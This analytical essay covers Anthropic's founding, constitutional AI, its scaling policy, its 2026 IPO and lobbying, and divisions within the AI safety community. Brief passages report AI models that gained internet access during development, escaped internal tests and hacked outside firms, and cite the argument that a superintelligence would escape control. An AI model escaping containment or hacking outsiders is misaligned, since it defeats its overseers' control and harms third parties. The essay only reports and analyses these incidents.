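Anthropic's best-known technical departure is in how it turns a language model into an assistant. In the usual method, which Amodei helped develop at OpenAI, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the assistant for answers that score well. In December 2022 Anthropic published a variant called constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human judgments with written principles.

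1. The model answers a request that is likely to produce something harmful.
2. Developers prompt it to criticise the answer against one of the principles and rewrite it, then train it on the rewritten answers.
3. The retrained model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better.
4. Training rewards answers of the kind it picked.

Anyone can read Anthropic's written principles and argue about them, which is harder to do with thousands of human preferences. OpenAI published its own rules for model behaviour in May 2024 and later that year described training models to reason about its written safety policies. But three months before Anthropic's paper, DeepMind had used human judges to train a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 written rules. Other companies would probably have adopted written principles without the split, though perhaps later.

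Chris Olah led research at OpenAI on interpretability, the study of what a model is computing internally, and continued it at Anthropic, which he co-founded. In May 2024 his team identified millions of internal patterns in a commercial version of Claude, each matching a concept. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. Sixteen days later OpenAI published 16 million patterns from GPT-4, found with a similar method. Independent researchers had used that method on small models in 2023. The split did not create this research, though it may have given it more money and staff.

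Neither technique changed the basic product. Both companies train large language models on huge amounts of text, then adjust them with feedback. Hao concludes that Anthropic differed from OpenAI in style, not substance. Anthropic's clearest effect on the course of AI was probably commercial. Big Technology reports that it sold mainly to businesses while OpenAI focused on consumers, and its coding tools did well enough that OpenAI has had to compete for programmers. But OpenAI's models already powered a coding assistant in 2021, so this looks like a change of emphasis. Livermore, the breakaway weapons laboratory, built different warheads partly because a rule kept it from duplicating Los Alamos's work, but AI companies are free to copy each other.

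### The safety frameworks

Amodei wanted companies to copy each other's good practices. He argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if a company adopts a good practice and prospers, its rivals will imitate it, and he called this a "race to the top". The main test of this idea is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023.

The policy sorted models into safety levels, based on the containment levels biologists use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic would test each new model for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company promised to pause if it could not provide that protection in time.

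OpenAI published a similar framework three months later and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei takes some credit, saying that employees at other companies used Anthropic's policy to push for one of their own. But METR, a research group that tests AI models, had been promoting the same idea, and the British government asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example probably led companies to publish their frameworks sooner and shaped the contents, while governments gave them a separate reason to write them.

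The frameworks affected some of the companies' decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons, and OpenAI took similar precautions with a product that July. Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to the premise. Habryka said the name implied that companies can scale up responsibly and should do so by default.

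Amodei had conceded in 2024 that nobody could trust companies to follow voluntary plans without supervision, though he hoped Anthropic would. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if other companies did not. Goldman (2026) explains in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that the company would no longer hold back a new model just because it did not yet know how to make it safe. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called this the removal of a core safety commitment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", and thought its policies had always neglected the harm that existing chatbots do.

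In June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic said the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes the proposal as an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The proposal would not require Anthropic to give up anything until the others agreed, but it is consistent with the economist Gan's model, in which one lab slowing down achieves far less than a rule for all labs.

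OpenAI had also loosened its rules. Goldman notes that in 2024 it dropped its explicit ban on military uses, and that Jan Leike, who left for Anthropic that year, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Yet it was OpenAI that paused training in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to part of this work, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one in development had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also introduced safety cases, documents in which developers must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for its next use.

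OpenAI's own accidents are enough to explain these pauses, and nothing suggests that it copied them from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that models from both companies had escaped internal tests and hacked other firms. On this point, at least, ten years of concern about safety had not made Anthropic's practice clearly better than OpenAI's.

### A second company in control

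The split most clearly changed who controlled frontier AI. Without it, OpenAI would have had one fewer rival, and the Amodeis would not have had their own company. Anthropic's founders relied on outside backers, as most successful breakaways do. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested a reported $500 million before it collapsed, and Amazon later invested $8 billion.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*) and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Tangermann values the company at over $1.3 trillion, while Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading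 as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives a higher figure.

Anthropic's founders tried to keep investors from taking over. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake. The seven co-founders control one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The arrangement therefore depends on Anthropic's employees, and OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023.

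Financial commitments may restrict Anthropic more than votes do. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computers and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments of that size will make it hard for the company to slow down while its competitors don't. The prospectus warns that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, but Mowshowitz thinks it plays them down. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and that the company defended its safeguards as among the industry's strongest. On 24 November, five days after trading began, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as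 it Goes Public".

Anthropic's size has given it political influence, but its disputes with the American government show that this influence is limited. Early in 2026 the company wanted to restrict the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused and blacklisted it, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline, according to Fortune (2026). By then the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers.

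The Pentagon dispute also shows the danger of rivalry between former colleagues, as the racing model described earlier would predict. Amodei called OpenAI's statements "mendacious" in a message to staff, and Altman has accused Anthropic of "doublespeak". Still, Goldman notes that the two companies have tested each other's models for safety before release.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

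Some members of the AI safety community think Anthropic's founders caused the harm they were warning about. These critics start with work done at OpenAI before the split. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future co-founders and their OpenAI colleagues published a paper showing that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand Nvidia chips at once, when students at leading universities were glad to have ten. He overruled some colleagues who proposed a more gradual approach.

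On this view, people with a reputation for caution made reckless growth look respectable. Safety-minded donors and engineers supported a company they would have opposed had it been an ordinary technology firm. Publishing the methods also helped competitors. The critics accept that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI but do not think that is a high enough standard.

According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), the company answers that powerful AI will arrive whether or not cautious people build it, so they should be at the frontier, where they can study the best models and influence the rules. It also expects competition over safety to push rivals to raise their standards. The frameworks of 2023 and 2024 support this second claim, but the changes of 2026 count against it. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent training from human feedback at OpenAI, offers another defence. If companies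 had waited, they would have had more and cheaper chips when they scaled up, and AI would have improved more abruptly. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed.

The inevitability argument in both defences is open to question. In its favour, Baidu's researchers had found the same steady gains from size while Amodei worked there, and published them in 2017. That year Google also invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it made its own AI chips, so somebody would have combined these things sooner or later.

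But Google did little with its invention, according to Big Technology. Hao reports that after GPT-3 appeared, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged the company to pool its computing power for one giant model, but its leaders refused until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders turned down similar requests. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for such a vague goal. Hao concludes that nobody else was ready to spend on this scale until OpenAI had shown that it was worthwhile. Google's resources make a long delay unlikely, so I estimate the acceleration at a year or two, with a wide margin of error.

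That acceleration came from OpenAI while the future founders of Anthropic still worked there, and GPT-3 was already on sale when they resigned. The charge that safety researchers sped up AI therefore applies much more to what they did between 2018 and 2020 than to their decision to leave.

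## Where is the AI safety community divided now, and would unity give it more influence?

The argument over Anthropic's founders is part of a wider one among people who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They disagree about whether to work for the frontier labs or oppose them, and about whether to halt advanced AI or make it safer as companies build it. Many of them also disagree with researchers in AI ethics, who care more about the harm AI already does.

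### Working inside the labs or opposing them

In October 2026 Dario Amodei defended working inside the labs in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei repeated the "race to the top" argument and added that it works far better if the company setting the example is "at the frontier". On this view, commercial success is part of the safety plan.

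Opponents answer that this reasoning could excuse almost anything a company does to stay ahead. One of them is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, posting as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Soares is unsure whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone's life because you would do it more safely than your rivals, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

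Much of this disagreement is about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic looks very good if careful work and good intentions are enough. If far more is needed, being the most careful competitor won't help much.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than an existing bill, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would override so much state law, he did not think it was clearly better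 than passing nothing.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft bill only put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked what they might look like. It did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it.

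Calvin then listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its warnings. They included making computing deals worth $500 billion, dropping its promise to pause, and sending Congress a letter that said a faulty set-up best explained the incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei called four of the nine ordinary business and defended two as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three better, including the letter and the bill.

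Amodei also gave his own list of choices that had cost the company money. Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put strict limits on biological questions, refused to sell to companies based in China and fought the Pentagon. He thanked Calvin for the scrutiny and wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

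Lobbying is a good test of the argument for working inside AI companies, because an influential company could get stricter rules for everyone. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it helped pass a state law and then circulated a federal draft that would have weakened state laws. After the draft leaked, critics outside the company got it to concede within days that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and to promise a rewrite.

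### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, opponents published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signers say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

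The Center for AI Safety said in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had joined a coalition in signing. But in the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, wrote that the Center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The signers are an odd mixture. They include Soares and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, as well as Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long attacked the ideas behind much AI safety work. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did the mathematician Peter Scholze, the psychologist Steven Pinker and a former prime minister of Nepal. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Constantin that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (*‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

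The signatories could agree because they were criticising a company, not proposing a policy. The phrase "self-serving regulation" helps, since people can read it in opposite ways. Constantin reports that the Center complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Somebody who opposes such bills could sign the same words believing that Anthropic wants rules that burden its competitors. The signatories call on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but not to support any law, pause or rival.

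It had no obvious effect on investors, since the shares rose on their debut the next day. It may matter more to the engineers Anthropic wants to hire, many of whom chose the company for its reputation, but nobody has measured that. Amodei had already answered much the same charges in his reply to Calvin.

### Do jobs and money keep people quiet?

When staff rarely criticise their employer, outsiders can't easily tell whether it discourages criticism or attracts people who have no wish to criticise it. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Anthropic had put similar promises into some severance agreements. Both companies dropped the practice after OpenAI's use of it became public.

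A public statement on the pace of AI development, signed by employees of several AI companies in July 2026, offers some evidence about the views of current staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from 28 July, shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The statement was hardly a rebellion, since OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, but 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

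By contrast, none of the roughly 90 people named on the MisAnthropic Statement's website lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Many are professors, some of them retired. Employees of those companies may be afraid to sign, or they may think the statement is wrong.

Some people speak out by leaving. On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said on X that AI could cause human extinction. The post spread widely, and leaving gave Coxon a larger audience than most employees ever have. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. According to Soares, Amodei told an interviewer that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, and Coxon denied this almost immediately.

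The financial reasons to stay are now very large. A Fortune headline put the gain to Anthropic's staff from the share sale at $430 billion, and another described its founders' pledge to give away $112 billion as "voluntary, revocable". If much of that money goes to AI safety charities, they will depend on the financial success of a company they are supposed to watch.

Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. The Center for AI Safety had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy but still organised the harshest public attack on Anthropic so far. Funding probably has more effect on who can afford to work full time as a critic than on what established critics say.

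### Halting AI or making it safer

People who want a halt think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. If they are right, making a chatbot safer does little to reduce the danger, because its makers will go on to build more capable systems. PauseAI therefore campaigns for an international agreement between governments to stop the most advanced AI development.

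Others want to make AI safer as companies build it, and they need current models to study. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research group FAR.AI, is based on one researcher's interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Two argued for focusing on systems like today's even if the first human-level AI turns out to be different, because nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist. One compared this to watching an oncoming truck even though heart disease kills more people.

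The specialists disagreed about the danger. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which an AI seizes control because its goals differ from ours, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the slow collapse of human institutions. Some thought the movement's support for the leading labs was a mistake because it encouraged a race, and others thought the same of its campaign for a pause. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the strongest case for a halt is missing.

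This division had narrowed by the autumn of 2026. More than a thousand lab employees had signed a statement about the pace of AI development, and the heads of their companies had called for a slowdown. The remaining dispute is largely about who should slow down first. Anthropic, as described earlier, says the labs should slow down together. Campaigners can point out that the labs kept building more powerful models while they talked about slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

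### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study who gains and who suffers when companies and governments use AI. They work on biased decisions, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and data that companies collect without consent. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on the history of governing technology, describes a test of nearly 200 facial recognition programs by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Almost all performed very unevenly, with false matches a hundred times as common for images of West African men as for those of eastern European men. Police have wrongly arrested several Black men after such matches.

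AI ethics researchers argue that a fixation on future disasters takes money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. The AI Now Institute criticises Anthropic on these grounds, and notes that criminals have used Claude for fraud and, recently, to steal Mexican government data. Ethics researchers also question the aim of "aligning" AI with human values, because somebody has to decide whose values count.

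Safety researchers reply that a catastrophe may leave no chance to correct mistakes, so they have to prepare before the evidence is complete. Some also complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. Each side can hold its view without denying the harms that concern the other, but they compete for funding, public attention and provisions in the law.

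#### How far apart are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 phrases typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to remove papers that matched a phrase but belonged to neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

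They scored each paper by dividing its safety phrases by all the phrases it matched. A score of 1 was pure safety, 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. A paper with three safety phrases and one ethics phrase, for example, scored 0.75. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. They then linked people who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

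One study found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. Of the collaborations involving a safety specialist, 73.5 per cent were with another safety specialist, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. So for every 100 collaborations between the camps, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Together, those make 491 out of 591, which is the overall 83.1 per cent.

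That sum doesn't include a third group, so the 83.1 per cent apparently leaves out the mixed authors or counts them on one side. Yet mixed authors, who use both vocabularies, make up 51 per cent of the 4,564 regular authors in the network, so the figure describes specialists rather than the whole field. Specialists do favour their own camp, though. If they had chosen partners regardless of camp, only about half of these collaborations would have stayed within one.

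Roytburg and Miller also report that 5 per cent of papers account for over 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. In their detailed results, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two sides. This is little evidence that the connection between these camps is unusually fragile, because a few prolific people hold almost any network of co-authors together. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains.

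The better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers can reach each other through five or fewer co-authors, against 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. The gap is real but modest.

Co-authorship cannot show whether researchers read, cite or learn from the other camp, or why they work apart. Philosophical hostility is one possible reason, but people also tend to write with colleagues in their own department who know the same methods. The keywords measure vocabulary rather than belief, so a paper about making image recognition more robust counts as safety even if its authors have never thought about extinction. The study also excludes preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

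#### Four ways to treat the other camp

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other. They had a language model score 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers from 1 to 4 on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They then used the scores to sort the papers into four groups.

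| Approach | What the researchers do | Papers | Possible benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's arguments alone | 3,373 | Time for technical work | Crude ideas about the other side go unchallenged |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share venues and mention each other politely | 72 | A united front toward regulators | Problems that belong to both fields go unstudied |
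| Critical bridging | Work together on shared problems and state their disagreements | 59 | Methods that serve both fields | Pressure to blur real differences |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | 32 | Exposes hidden assumptions | Personal attacks and entrenched positions |

Ethics papers were more often confrontational than safety papers (1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent), while safety papers more often bridged the two fields (2.14 per cent against 1.19 per cent). All these shares are small, and the classification was uncertain. The researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores, and they revised their own judgments after reading its explanations.

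Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they measure it by what a paper leaves out. Their 95.4 per cent figure is therefore easy to misread, because most specialised papers have no reason to discuss another field. About a fifth of the disengaged papers concern robustness to attacks and similar faults, while none of the 59 bridging papers do. The two fields overlap mainly on which values an AI should follow, though researchers in both are also concerned about opaque systems, unreliable tests and weak regulation.

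Differences in method also keep researchers apart. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to place less value on studies of human subjects and collaborated less across disciplines. Most of the sample came through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so the divide is probably wider among researchers elsewhere.

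By the definition in the first section, this divide is mostly not a schism, though Roytburg and Miller call it one. The two fields grew up separately, with different founders, funders and conferences, and never acted as one community. Uniting them would therefore mean building a coalition that has never existed.

### Has the movement split too often?

Soon after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, a user on the forum LessWrong argued in *The AI safety movement is way too sectarian* that safety researchers kept giving up influence to stay pure. The examples included Leike's departure, the founding of Anthropic, and a proposal to blacklist whoever had approved a $30 million donation to OpenAI. The user also argued that influence requires money, computing power and standing, which only the largest companies have enough of, and that raising the alarm years before the danger is visible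 uses up credibility.

The post wrongly predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance because it could never match the computing power of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Two and a half years later, investors value Anthropic at over a trillion dollars. A breakaway group can therefore gain influence, though critics would say Anthropic did so by becoming the kind of company its founders had left.

Other users challenged the claim that influence exists only inside the labs. One pointed out that the head of an agency that regulates the labs has more power over them than a mid-level executive. The post had said that METR, an outside group that tests AI models, would probably have little or no effect. Another user replied, "I work at DeepMind and have been influenced by METR." The post's author conceded the point but expected companies to ignore METR when its advice threatened their business.

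#### When variety helps

Another reply was that opinions in such an uncertain field ought to differ. Suppose, for example, that 100 researchers can work on two approaches, A and B, only one of which addresses the real danger, and they think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is A. Suppose also that quadrupling the researchers on an approach only doubles their progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. If all 100 working on the right approach would achieve 1 unit of progress, uniting behind A yields 0.6 on average. Splitting evenly yields about 0.71 whichever approach is right, and the best division, with 69 people on A and 31 on B, yields about 0.72 on average.

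Now suppose the task is to pass a law, which requires at least 80 of the 100 to support the same bill. An even split then achieves nothing, and unity is worth 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Variety helps when people don't know which answer is right and each extra person adds less than the last, while unity helps when a group has to reach a threshold.

AI safety has already benefited once from disagreement. Daniel Filan, one of the 17 specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but language models took over instead. A community that had worked only on systems like AlphaGo would have had little to say about ChatGPT. Filan thought people might be making the same mistake about language models.

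Agreement can also make a mistake harder to notice, because people who read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes, as in the earlier calculation with correlated judgments. Several of the specialists listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among the movement's faults. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging safety and ethics, also warn that forcing the two together could dilute both.

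But division weakens a community's influence when officials have to choose. In 1945 they could disregard the Chicago physicists' objections to using the atomic bomb because four eminent physicists had advised otherwise. A legislator who doesn't want to pass an AI safety bill can likewise find a respected specialist who opposes it. The most useful unity is therefore narrow agreement on a particular demand, such as independent audits or protection for staff who report dangers, among people who still disagree about nearly everything else. The MisAnthropic Statement drew signers with a wide range of views but made no particular demand.

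### Do extreme factions help moderate ones?

One faction may make another more persuasive even if they disagree. A movement's extreme wing, which social scientists call its radical flank, might make moderates look reasonable or discredit the whole cause.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants read the same description of the moderate group, but the other group could have radical aims, radical tactics such as destroying property, or neither. When the other group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose. Participants also saw the moderate group as less extreme and identified with it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

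A British survey suggests how large the effect might be outside an experiment. Researchers questioned 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose slightly, from about 50 to 53 per cent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Because there was no comparison group, the researchers could not rule out other causes. In earlier experiments, Feinberg and Willer found that extreme tactics reduce support for the group that uses them.

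The findings don't fit AI well. PauseAI has radical aims but campaigns lawfully, and in the experiments radical aims alone had no effect. A few activists have gone further, including one who held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in 2025, but a hunger strike is still far from destroying property. More importantly, the radicals in those studies were attacking somebody other than the moderates. The MisAnthropic Statement's signers were attacking the company that presents itself as the moderate option, and a reader could easily come away trusting Anthropic less. If anyone benefits, it is more likely to be groups that want regulation without a halt. The experiments also measured public sympathy, whereas a few executives and officials decide AI policy.

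### Why experts cannot do it alone

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* raises a more basic objection to seeking unity, arguing that self-policing by experts has never been enough, however well they cooperate. In one of its cases, American physicists together withheld work on fission after 1940 to avoid signaling that a bomb was possible. Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers had become scarce in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that it was, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

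The polygraph, or lie detector, is a better test because scientists largely agreed about it. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, built his version in 1921 and soon used it to find a thief in a boarding house. Newspapers loved it, but courts were more careful. After a murder trial in 1922, a federal court ruled that scientific evidence must rest on methods generally accepted by scientists, and the polygraph did not qualify. Scientists kept warning that it was unreliable, which helped keep it out of courtrooms.

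Outside the courts, the same warnings achieved little. In 1983 a congressional research office found limited scientific evidence that the polygraph worked. It also estimated that American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to screen staff. Most private employers stopped only after Congress banned the practice in 1988. Scientists were as united about using the polygraph in job interviews as they were about using it in trials, but judges could exclude the results and no one had the same power over employers before the ban.

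The claim that voluntary restraint is never enough is slightly too strong. The biologists' 1974 moratorium held without any law until the NIH adopted rules. Voluntary restraint seems to work best as a stopgap while someone with authority prepares to take over.

Public institutions can also do harm. The secrecy laws that followed the Manhattan Project gave officials a way to silence scientists who criticised nuclear policy, and investigators smeared members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists as Communist sympathisers. An AI regulator could protect the companies it supervises or punish their critics. These are reasons to design the institution carefully, and the labs' critics and employees could both help with that. For now they are backing different drafts. Anthropic has said it will revise its draft, and many safety advocates would rather Congress started from a stronger one.
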